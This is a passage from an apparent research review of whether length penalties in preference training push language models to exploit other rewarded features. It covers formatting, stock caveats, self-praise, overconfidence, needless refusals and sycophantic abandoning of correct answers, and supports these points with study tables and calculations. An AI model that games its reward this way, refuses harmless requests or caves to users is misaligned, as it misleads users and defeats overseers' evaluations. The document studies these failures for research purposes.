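The length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate preferences at equal length, so it should be compared with the third column, where the gaps are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. Hu and colleagues instead compare the first two columns, and conclude from a 24-point gap for concise answers that the measure fits human preferences badly. Even in the third column, the 9.5-point gap is large. When GPT-4 was instructed to be relevant and logical as well as detailed, people preferred its answers even at similar length, and the length-controlled win rate did not reflect this preference at all.

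The matching is also loose, because each band is 200 words wide and a 40-word answer can be compared with a 180-word one. People may therefore still have rated the concise answers low because they were shorter or contained less information.

On the same benchmark, DPO lengthened the answers of three TÜLU 2 models by 39% to 45%. It raised their ordinary win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, and their win rates against opponents with answers of similar length by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. So between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained at similar length. The remaining gain could come from better content or from any of the preferences that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

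### Length-controlled win rates can still be gamed

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that a score adjusted for length can still depend on length. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then ran AlpacaEval with stricter and looser limits. The same model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% across these runs.

A six-point range is large on this scale. In the same paper, ordinary DPO training raised the original Llama model's length-controlled win rate by 3.4 points, from 22.9% to 26.3%, so a developer could gain more by finding the most favourable answer length than from this round of preference training. Some of the range probably reflects real quality, since a strict limit forces a model to leave useful things out. But if a developer tries several lengths and reports only the best result, the score reflects that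 search as well as the model's quality.

The paper's solution is to write the length limit into the prompt. An answer that exceeds it loses automatically, and the judge compares the rest as usual. The limits were demanding for models of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo exceeded them in almost half of its answers. The automatic loss removes the reward for exceeding the limit, and stating the limit makes clear what length the user wants. Neither changes what the judge favours in answers that comply, so flattery or an invented detail can still win.

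## Do policies fill the same length with lists, repetition and caveats?

Length control may not be why a policy learns to use the lists, bold text or padding that judges favour, because policies can exploit lists even while longer responses are still rewarded. To show that length control is the cause, researchers would have to train two policies from the same starting point with the same reward model, control length in only one, and count the lists in both policies' responses.

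A limited search found no study that tested this for lists, bold text, repetition or padding. Papers on length control tend to report benchmark scores and average lengths. *How2Everything* (2026), for example, describes models trained to write step-by-step instructions, with and without a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 149 tokens and scored 67.0 on the paper's benchmark without this reward, and averaged 97 tokens and scored 48.6 with it. The paper attributes the higher score to verbosity hacking, but the shorter instructions may also have left out useful steps. A separate reward checked the format of the steps in these runs, so the policy had little freedom to change its formatting.

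Most of the evidence therefore concerns whether policies exploit these features at all.

### From a taste for bold text to a policy that uses it

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced formatting preferences from judges to reward models, then to policies. They took answers with a pattern such as bold text, removed only that pattern, and had judges choose between the two versions. With ties counted as half, GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 89.5% of 200 pairs and the version with a list in 75.8%. Removing bold or list markers hardly changes an answer's length, so length control would leave these preferences in place.

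The table shows how often two of the open reward models they tested, FsfairX and OffsetBias, chose the version with the pattern. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers had trained further to remove several biases, apparently including length bias.

| Pattern | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, ...") | 59.5% | 30.5% |
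| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Emoji | 15.0% | 28.0% |

The preference for lists grew and the preference for bold shrank. The figures for emoji and exclamation marks also rose, but only towards 50%, which would mean no preference. The result for lists looks like substitution inside a reward model, but the extra training targeted several biases at once, so length may not be responsible. The comparison also did not include training a policy.

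Zhang and colleagues then created formatting preferences by starting with preference data that had no bold text or lists and adding pairs in which an answer with bold text or a list beat the same answer without it. The first column gives the added pairs as a share of the data.

| Added pairs | Reward model chooses bold | Reward model chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
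| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A few hundred added pairs were enough to give the reward model a strong preference for the pattern. The two answers in each added pair differ only in the pattern, so the model can fit the label only by rewarding the pattern, and no other pair in the data trains it to do the opposite.

The policy experiments used a somewhat larger share of biased data than the "less than 1%" in the paper's summary. One reward model's training data included 1.4% added pairs for lists, another's included 1.4% for bold, and a third's included 2.1% for both. With the third reward model, increasing N in best-of-N sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Offline DPO increased the use of bold text and lists with all the reward models, including the one with no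 added pairs.

For the remaining runs, the team chose a starting model that rarely used bold. They compared one round of DPO with PPO and with three rounds of iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new answers each round for the reward model to label.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
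| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Methods that keep scoring new answers exploited the preference more. Once some answers contain bold text, the reward model can score them higher in the next round, and the policy learns to use bold text more often.

But the added pairs cannot explain the whole increase. Other teams trained two models from the same starting point without the added pairs. One used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%, and the other used bold in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. Ordinary preference data can evidently have the same effect.

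Zhang and colleagues neither fixed nor reported the length of the trained policies' answers. They counted answers with at least one list or bold passage, and a longer answer has more room for one, so some of the rise could be a by-product of length. Their comparison of reward models is better evidence of exploitation. Offline DPO produced more bold text with the reward model biased towards bold than with the one without that bias, so policies do respond to a reward for formatting. The study did not test whether they respond more strongly under length control, because the length-controlled win rate in the table adjusts only the evaluation.

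They also adapted ODIN's two-score method to formatting. Correcting for both bold and lists reduced how often the reward model preferred bold from 89.0% to 50.5% and lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little change in accuracy on a general test. When they corrected for only one of the two, they reported only the preference for that one, so we can't tell whether removing one preference strengthened the other. They used the corrected model to re-rank existing policies, not to train a new policy.

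### When several reward models make the same mistake

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether averaging several reward models cancels such quirks. The five models in each group learned from the same preference data but started from language models pretrained with different random seeds. Averaging their scores gave better policies than a single reward model did, but some features still drifted a long way.

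On helpful conversations, about 8% of the answers in the preference data used a particular list format. The share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers, so a developer checking the data for a bias towards lists would have found nothing to correct. After reinforcement learning with the group's average score, about half of the policy's answers used the format.

Under the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, a small reward advantage is enough to produce this increase. The policy had first learned to imitate the preferred answers, so suppose it initially used lists in 8% of its answers, as they did. Going from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds of a list by 11.5, which requires a score advantage of 2.4 × β. If β is 0.1, the advantage is 0.24 points, which corresponds to winning only 56% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula.

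Averaging fails here because it cancels only errors that differ between reward models. If each of the five gives lists an extra 0.24 points, so does their average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as the group grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for the shared, biased average. The same would apply to a group of length-debiased reward models that all gave lists extra points.

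Summaries of Reddit posts also changed, doubling in length. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post doubled too. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the policy copied more, but a summary twice as long would share about twice as much text with its post even if the policy copied in the same way. Copying per character of summary seems to have barely changed.

When summaries were rewarded for factual consistency with a news article, they became shorter and left out numbers. Omitting a figure avoids the risk of getting it wrong, so vagueness increased the reward without adding length.

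### Which padding can survive a limit?

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, sorted padding into types. They asked 14 language models questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long, told the models to be as concise as possible, and counted any longer response as verbose. On average, the open models were verbose 40% of the time and the closed ones 29%. From verbose responses that were not fully correct, they identified five types:

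| Type | Example | Extra length |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "It is very large", for a dataset of 3,029 items | Often none |
| Repeating the question | "Pistacia has more species", when asked which of two genera has more | Part of a sentence |
| Enumerating | "Pig, donkey, rabbit", for bunny costumes | Grows with each guess |
| Needless detail | A runner's time added to the name | A few tokens per detail |
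| Needless format | Quotation marks around the answer | One or two tokens |

These models were following an instruction and had not been trained under a length penalty, but the types still help us work out what such a penalty would remove. Under a per-token penalty, padding remains if it adds more reward than the penalty on its tokens takes away. Under a fixed limit, it has to add more reward than the content it displaces.

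Restating the question should disappear early, because it uses many tokens to repeat what the judge already has. Length control is much less likely to remove bold text, since the markers around a phrase add only a few tokens. List markers also add few tokens, and a list can save words by dropping the connections between points. Vague wording may even save tokens, as the factuality experiment suggests. A stock caveat such as "Consult a professional if unsure" falls in between. It adds five words, so it survives only if the judge rewards caveats.

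Enumerating depends heavily on the reward. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that learned to give lists of sometimes more than 100 items when the reward depended on finding the correct answer in the list. The remedy was to multiply the reward by

max(0, 1 − λ × (number of items − 1))

With λ at 0.05, a five-item list keeps 80% of its reward and a 21-item list keeps none. A per-token penalty would be less precise, because it would also penalise an explanation of why one diagnosis is right.

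Reward may not be the only cause of padding. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, the models were less certain when they gave longer responses, and verbose responses contained about 12 percentage points less of the correct answer than concise ones. If a model pads because it does not know the answer, removing the reward for length would not remove that cause.

### Why policies rarely just repeat themselves

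Repetition is the simplest way to fill space, but the KL penalty usually penalizes it heavily because the reference policy rarely repeats itself. Suppose the reference policy repeats a whole paragraph in one answer out of 10,000. For the trained policy to do so half the time, repetition must have a reward advantage of 9.2 × β. If the reference policy uses lists in 8% of answers, they need an advantage of only 2.4 × β to reach the same rate. Even if the reward model scored both features equally, the policy would adopt lists long before repetition.

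A small β weakens the KL penalty, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. Once a model has begun to loop, each further repeat also tends to become more probable under the reference policy, so most of the penalty comes from the first repeat. The penalty also does little to discourage phrases that are already common in the reference policy's answers. If half of those answers end with "I hope this helps", a policy that ends every answer that way incurs a penalty of only 0.69 × β per answer.

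Length control should discourage repetition further, since a repeated paragraph uses as many tokens as a new one and rarely raises the judge's score. Policies are therefore unlikely to replace length with repetition, unless particular words raise the reward.

### Rubrics that pay for items

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built rewards of that kind to watch a policy discover them. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt. A second judge looked for one chosen feature, and the reward was

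rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were certain words, a tone with phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench), adding one feature per run. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs:

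| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio early in training | Training step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Wording | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Wording | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in unsuccessful answers. Within each dataset, the policy was slower to discover features that were more common in unsuccessful answers, which makes sense because training was discouraging those answers for other reasons.

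Self-praise began late but then spread quickly, as wording and tone did. The format spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. This was probably in part because the format was hard for the model to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the starting model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of trials and the others in at least 95%. The format never spread on HealthBench, nor did the tone on VerInstruct, perhaps because each was rare there.

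A run that ended at step 400 would have shown no exploitation of self-praise, although the reward for it was there from the beginning. Finding no substitution after a short run with length control is therefore weak evidence that none will occur.

The exploits hurt performance in ways that a general chat benchmark did not detect. On VerInstruct, the policy that learned self-praise scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 for the same training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, the general chat benchmark, it scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5. In the VerInstruct run that rewarded wording, several AI auditors that read the training logs described answers stuffed with the word "empower", and one also noticed that the answers were getting longer. Because the runs had no length control, they show how policies learn to exploit a rewarded feature, but not whether a length penalty leads them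 to do so.

Ordinary rubrics may create similar incentives without a planted bonus. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that require an answer to include something, and 8.6% to criteria that check correctness or list things to avoid. After the policy was trained on medical questions, three leading AI judges using the rubric preferred it to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

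The paper suggests that policies can easily earn credit with standard disclaimers and heavy formatting. It does not isolate the effect of either, and the answers also became much longer, so this evidence again comes from policies without length control.

A length limit could make the problem worse, because it favours criteria that need few words. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that, with the usual weighted sum, an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the points with easier ones. For example, a hypothetical medical rubric gives five points for explaining the correct dose, which takes 40 words, and two points each for four easy items, such as a disclaimer, that take ten words each. With 80 words available, the policy includes everything and earns 13 points. With only 40, it can earn five points for the dose or eight for the easy items. A penalty of 0.15 points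 per word has the same effect, since the dose explanation then earns five points but loses six, while each easy item earns two and loses 1.5. In this example, length control leads the policy to replace the dose with easy items, but nobody seems to have tested how often real rubrics work this way.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried to remove the incentive directly. They compared a standard reward for covering the criteria with a reward called FORK, which also depends on precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. To judge necessity, a language model matches sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one point of credit, and the sentences that address it share that point equally, so making the same point twice halves the credit for each sentence. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. The version of FORK in the table uses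 the reward

2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

so high coverage cannot make up for very low precision. The results are for medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| Policy | Coverage | Precision | Length relative to start | Wins against start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (Qwen2.5-7B) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage reward with two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
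| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

The two general criteria, that the judge should reject padding and that answers should be factually correct, barely helped, probably because they were only two items in a long list. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage, and its answers were 2.6 times shorter than those from the coverage reward, with twice the precision. The shorter answers were not more densely padded, but FORK penalises unnecessary sentences directly, unlike a length penalty.

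Ryu and colleagues discard greetings, headings and transitions before counting sentences to measure precision, so a policy could fill its answers with these without lowering its score.

### Counting per 100 tokens

Formatting and stock phrases are easy to count directly. Dividing by length keeps a long answer from looking worse merely because it is long:

rate = 100 × number of occurrences / number of tokens

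List items, bold spans, caveats and repeated phrases are useful to count. A caveat here is a statement that warns, disclaims or refers the reader elsewhere, so counting caveats takes a person or a language model. A repeated phrase is any run of three words that has already appeared in the answer.

Two invented answers to a question about a squeaking bicycle chain show how these rates work. Both are 50 words long, and for simplicity each word counts as one token and markup counts as zero. The plain answer reads: "Wipe the chain with a rag. Turn the pedals backwards and put one drop of chain oil on each link. Wait five minutes for it to soak in, then wipe off whatever is left on the outside, because it collects grit. Keep oil off the brakes, or they may slip."

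The formatted answer is:

> To stop your chain from squeaking:
>
> - **Clean:** wipe the chain
> - **Lubricate:** oil the chain
> - **Finish:** wipe the chain again
>
> **Note:** results may vary. Always follow your bicycle's manual. If unsure, consult a professional mechanic. Following these steps will help to stop your chain from squeaking. This answer covers every step.

| Measure | Plain answer | Formatted answer |
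|---|---|---|
| List items per 100 tokens | 0 | 6 |
| Bold spans per 100 tokens | 0 | 8 |
| Caveats per 100 tokens | 2 | 6 |
| Repeated phrases per 100 tokens | 0 | 10 |
| Necessary and correct statements | 4 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The two answers have the same token count. They differ on the other measures, but only the last, judged by hand here, reflects usefulness. The plain answer's single caveat protects the reader's brakes, while the formatted answer's three caveats would apply to almost any repair. The formatted answer's list would be a good way to present the steps if it included how much oil to use and where to put it.

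Rates can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a policy ends every answer with one caveat, and length control cuts its average answer from 200 tokens to 100. The rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 per 100 tokens, though the number of caveats hasn't changed. A researcher should report totals as well as rates, and compare the shortened answers with answers of similar length that the uncontrolled policy wrote to the same prompts. If the controlled policy's answers still contain more caveats, the difference can't be due to their shorter length.

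## Does a length penalty change confidence, refusals and accuracy?

Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with and without a length penalty and measured several features the penalty did not target. Under the strongest penalty, answers became shorter, stated confidence rose slightly, and the policy got many more factual questions wrong. A comparison of this kind is missing for lists and bold text.

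### One starting model, three penalties

Lamparth and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They trained with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, using groups of four answers and a β of 0.02. The length penalty λ was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. For each value, they trained four policies for 600 steps each, changing only the random seed. Training answers could not exceed 256 tokens.

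Every policy then took the same tests. It answered each of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a single letter. For each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz without answer options, it gave its best guess and estimated the probability that the guess was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the guesses against the correct answers.

Stated confidence is the average of those probabilities. Calibration error measures how far they are from the truth. The calculation sorts the guesses into ten bins by stated probability and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of guesses:

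calibration error = Σ (share of guesses in bin) × |average stated probability in bin − share correct in bin|

If a policy assigns a probability of 90% to every guess and gets 60% right, its calibration error is 0.30. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probabilities separate right guesses from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right guess has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means the probabilities separate them no better than chance.

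In the sycophancy test, a simulated user asked the policy whether it was sure of its answer. The table gives the share of correct answers that the policy then changed to wrong ones.

| | Start | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
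| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At λ = 8, length and all four TriviaQA measures changed by a statistically significant amount, but MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not. Training without a penalty left the TriviaQA measures unchanged, so the penalty, not preference training in general, made them worse.

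### Overconfidence or lost accuracy?

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as harmful substitution. They say the penalty moved optimisation pressure from length to confidence, which hurt factual accuracy. The result fits their definition, because an off-target feature shifted and the answers got worse, but that doesn't establish whether the policy learned to exploit confidence.

Most of the added calibration error comes from lower accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 (0.80 − 0.56) without a penalty and by 0.43 (0.84 − 0.41) at λ = 8. Of this 0.19 increase, 0.15 comes from lower accuracy and 0.04 from higher confidence.

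Lost accuracy could also explain nearly all of the fall in AUROC. Suppose the penalty turned 15 of every 100 guesses from right to wrong, at random, and left every stated probability unchanged. There would then be 59 wrong guesses per 100. A right guess would still have a 72% chance of beating each of the 44 old ones, but only a 50% chance against the 15 new ones, which have the same spread of probabilities as right guesses. The new AUROC would be

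(44 × 0.72 + 15 × 0.50) / 59 = 0.66

The measured value was 0.65, so a policy that lost some knowledge without becoming more confident would have produced almost the same results.

Whatever the cause, an average stated probability of 84% badly misleads users when only 41% of the guesses are right, and rescaling the probabilities would not restore the lost answers. But the remedy depends on the cause. The developer needs a better reward model if confident wording earns reward, whereas a smaller λ may be enough if the penalty is just too strong.

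The penalty was strong enough that brevity could outweigh large differences in quality. At λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens shorter than another gains four points, which corresponds to a 98% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. But a weaker incentive for quality cannot fully explain the drop in TriviaQA accuracy. Ordinary training had not raised accuracy, yet with the penalty accuracy fell well below the starting model's, so something in the training made the guesses worse.

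MMLU gives limited reassurance, because choosing a letter does not test whether a policy can recall an answer and write it down. Some of the loss on TriviaQA could come from malformed replies or refusals to guess. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals in these tests, but they consider an increase unlikely, partly because the grader compared guesses with the correct answers. Such a grader would still mark "I don't know" as wrong, so refusals could have lowered accuracy.

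There is a small hint of such a problem in the published averages. Calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy if both come from the same guesses. But at λ = 8 the calibration error is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43, a difference too large to be due to rounding. Some replies may have had no usable probability and been counted as wrong but left out of the calibration figure. Differences in how the study calculated the bins could also be responsible.

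### How far the experiment reaches

The accuracy figure of 0.41 has a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per policy, question sampling alone would give a much narrower interval, so the four policies must have differed greatly. At least one probably scored around 0.3 or lower, and at least one around 0.5 or higher, not far below the starting model. The penalty therefore seems to have greatly reduced accuracy in some runs and barely changed it in others, which suggests unstable training at least as much as a steady shift towards confidence.

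The runs were also small. Each update seems to have used four answers to one prompt, so a 600-step run would have covered about 600 prompts. All the runs used the same starting model, reward model and set of training prompts.

The 256-token cap left little verbosity exploitation to remove. Without a penalty, the average answer grew only from 192 tokens to 204. With the strong penalty, it fell to 170, 11% below the starting length. Shortening answers that were not inflated is a harsher test than preventing the kind of growth seen in Qwen3-8B.

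The middle setting, λ = 4, is closer to what a developer would normally want. Answers averaged 188 tokens, just below the starting length, and TriviaQA accuracy was 0.52 (interval 0.47 to 0.57, which includes the starting value). Lamparth and colleagues see this as an intermediate point where four seeds were too few to detect the effect. They may be right, but the data are equally compatible with almost no loss.

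### Why a penalty might remove hedges

The case for substitution relies on the plausible idea that a length penalty makes answers sound more confident by removing hedges. "The bridge probably opened in 1932, though I am not certain" has six more words than "The bridge opened in 1932". If each word is one token, the length penalty for the hedge is 0.48 points at λ = 8. This is 24 × β, so the KL penalty would do almost nothing to preserve the hedge.

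However, any other six words would incur the same penalty. Hedges disappear first only if they add less to the reward model's score than other words in the answer do. There is good evidence that this is true of many reward models. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favour high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer. Even adding a higher numerical confidence to an otherwise identical answer raised its score. *One Bias After Another* found that a reward model can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

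The preference for confident answers probably starts with human judges. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which raters disliked expressions of uncertainty, and other work in which people noticed fewer factual errors in more assertive text.

Leng and colleagues also found that models express more overconfidence after preference training than before it. In the runs without a length penalty, average confidence did not rise, going from 0.81 to 0.80. Perhaps 600 steps were too few, or Meta's earlier training had already produced most of the effect. Alternatively, a reward for length may have preserved hedges, much as it suppressed a competing feature in the three-feature example.

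Nobody has checked these explanations against the policies' ordinary answers. Lamparth and colleagues measured confidence in a separate quiz, where each reply is a guess and a confidence number, with no wordy hedges to cut. The reward model did not score those replies during training. If the penalty taught the policy to drop hedges elsewhere, the habit must have carried over to the numbers. They suggest a more direct test that compares answers to the same prompt to see whether stated confidence raises the reward when length is held constant.

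Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy looked for odd preferences in the same reward model but did not measure confidence either. The preference they found for invented details was present at every λ, so it cannot by itself explain why accuracy fell only under the penalty.

A policy could drop its hedges and still keep or add the stock caveats discussed in the previous section. A hedge such as "probably" marks a particular claim as doubtful, whereas a caveat such as "consult a professional" fits almost any medical answer. A rubric may give the caveat enough points to offset the length penalty on its tokens, while a reward model trained on preferences gives a lower score for the "probably". Counting both as cautious phrases would hide this change.

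A long answer can be a sign that the model is uncertain, as it was in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*. A policy trained to be brief on every question may be just as uncertain as before, but readers can no longer tell from the length of its answers.

### Refusals that survive a penalty

The other problem seen under a length penalty is too much caution. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO, using a reward model fitted to Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations. They included the length penalty from Singhal and colleagues, which for dialogue added (1 − length / 250) × σ to the score, where σ is the running standard deviation of the scores.

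During training, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. With ordinary PPO, the win rate fell sharply in the later stages. Adding a length penalty made training steadier, but the win rate still declined towards the end. Miao and colleagues attribute this decline to patterns that the penalty does not capture, such as excessive caution.

One example is a question about why serial killers got away with murder for so long in the 1970s and 1980s. The starting model answered it. The policy trained with ordinary PPO refused in about 180 words, urging the user to seek help and disconnect from the internet. The policy trained with the length penalty also refused, but in about 70 words and without the repetition.

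Since both policies refused, the example does not show that the penalty caused the refusal. The evidence is also only qualitative, because Miao and colleagues did not report how often each policy refused harmless questions. They had a suitable tool in GPT-4, which labelled answers as reward hacking if they drifted off the subject, refused needlessly or repeated themselves, and agreed with human experts in 97.5% of 200 cases. But Miao and colleagues reported these labels for ordinary PPO and their own method, EPPO, not for the policy with the length penalty.

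Overall, the length penalty probably prevented some of the harm from PPO training, although refusals remained. The study did not compare PPO with and without the penalty directly, but GPT-4 compared both with EPPO, which penalises a change in the activity of the model's final layer. On AlpacaFarm prompts with Llama3-8B, EPPO won 78% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and 71% with length-penalised PPO, counting ties as half a win. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the penalised policy would win about 59% of comparisons with the ordinary one and about 54% with the starting model.

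A length penalty could still encourage refusals. Under this penalty, a 50-token refusal gets 0.6 × σ more from the penalty term than a 200-token answer. If the reward model scores the two about equally, this difference could give the refusal the higher total reward.

Lamparth and colleagues describe two other signs of a link between corrections and refusals. One comes from CROME, a method by Srivastava and colleagues (2026) that trains reward models to ignore many irrelevant features at once. In best-of-N selection, CROME raised refusals of harmless prompts by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The increase is small, and CROME does not target length alone.

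The other sign is a larger effect, but it was measured only in a reward model. Wang and colleagues (2026) reweighted training pairs by their estimated effect on different parts of *RM-Bench*. On harmless requests that a model should answer, accuracy in the easy comparisons fell by 44 points. They traced the loss to the new weights, which reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. They did not train a policy with this reward model, so how many more refusals it would produce is unknown.

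### Sycophancy can rise with length and still favour short answers

In the study of Reddit posts about personal conflicts, answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Lamparth and colleagues found the same pattern in average lengths for six of the eight models. But when they measured sycophancy using a separate one-word verdict on whether the poster was at fault, the difference was only 15 characters and not statistically reliable.

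The larger difference may arise because agreement needs little explanation. "You did nothing wrong" can be a complete reply, while telling people they hurt a friend usually calls for reasons and some tact. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their answers from 877 characters to 734. The warmth training could have caused both changes separately.

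Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained one model, the Hacker, to find answers that a reward model overrates, and another, the Auditor, to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activity. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, verbose and sycophantic exploits produced nearly identical patterns of activity, an Auditor trained on either could detect the other, and a policy trained to exploit one also showed more of the other.

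Both findings can be true because the study of personal conflicts compares existing models' answers, after adjusting for the prompt, while Beigi and colleagues observed how a policy's behaviour changes as it learns to exploit a reward. If a reward model favours both length and agreement, training can increase both, even if the most agreeable answer to any one prompt tends to be short. In the three-feature example, two rewarded features with a covariance of −0.5 both rose during training.

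"Sycophancy" also refers to different behaviour in the two studies. Beigi and colleagues tested whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Abandoning an answer can take many words, since the model may apologise and then invent reasons for the wrong one. The other study looked at whether a model endorses someone's conduct, which takes fewer words.

What length control does to sycophancy therefore depends on which link is stronger. If learning to pad also teaches a policy to please, removing the reward for padding should reduce both. If short agreement mainly competes with longer criticism, a penalty on length should make agreement more common. Beigi and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B seem at first to support the more hopeful possibility:

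| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| PPO with an ODIN reward model | 48.4% | 67.2 |
| PPO with several averaged reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| PPO guided by the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

In its original form, ODIN separated length from the rest of the reward, and the policy trained with it was much less sycophantic than one trained with ordinary PPO. But averaging several reward models, which does not target length, gave nearly the same sycophancy rate and helpfulness score. Both policies may simply have learned less of everything that was rewarded. Helpfulness need not fall with sycophancy, since the Auditor reduced sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness.

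The GRPO experiment tests a length penalty more directly, and it supports neither possibility. The share of correct answers that the policy abandoned when challenged was 0.58 without a penalty and 0.60 at λ = 8, each with a margin of error of about 0.06. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model's rate of 0.65 left little room for an increase, but this is not very convincing, because more than a third of the correct answers were still kept. The test also measures how often the policy gives in to a user's doubts, so it cannot show whether the shorter answers endorsed bad conduct more often.

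## Can the correction overshoot and make short answers the new exploit?

Length control can make brevity the next feature that a policy exploits. If a correction subtracts more than length was adding to the score, the shorter of two equally good answers scores higher, and training pushes the policy to leave things out. Four recent reward models already lean toward shorter answers on mathematics problems, apparently because their developers had worked to remove a preference for longer ones.

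### Long correct answers against shorter wrong ones

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and the same final answer, which raised its average length to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the result after a correction explained below.

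| Reward model | Correct solution, ordinary length | Correct solution, long | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

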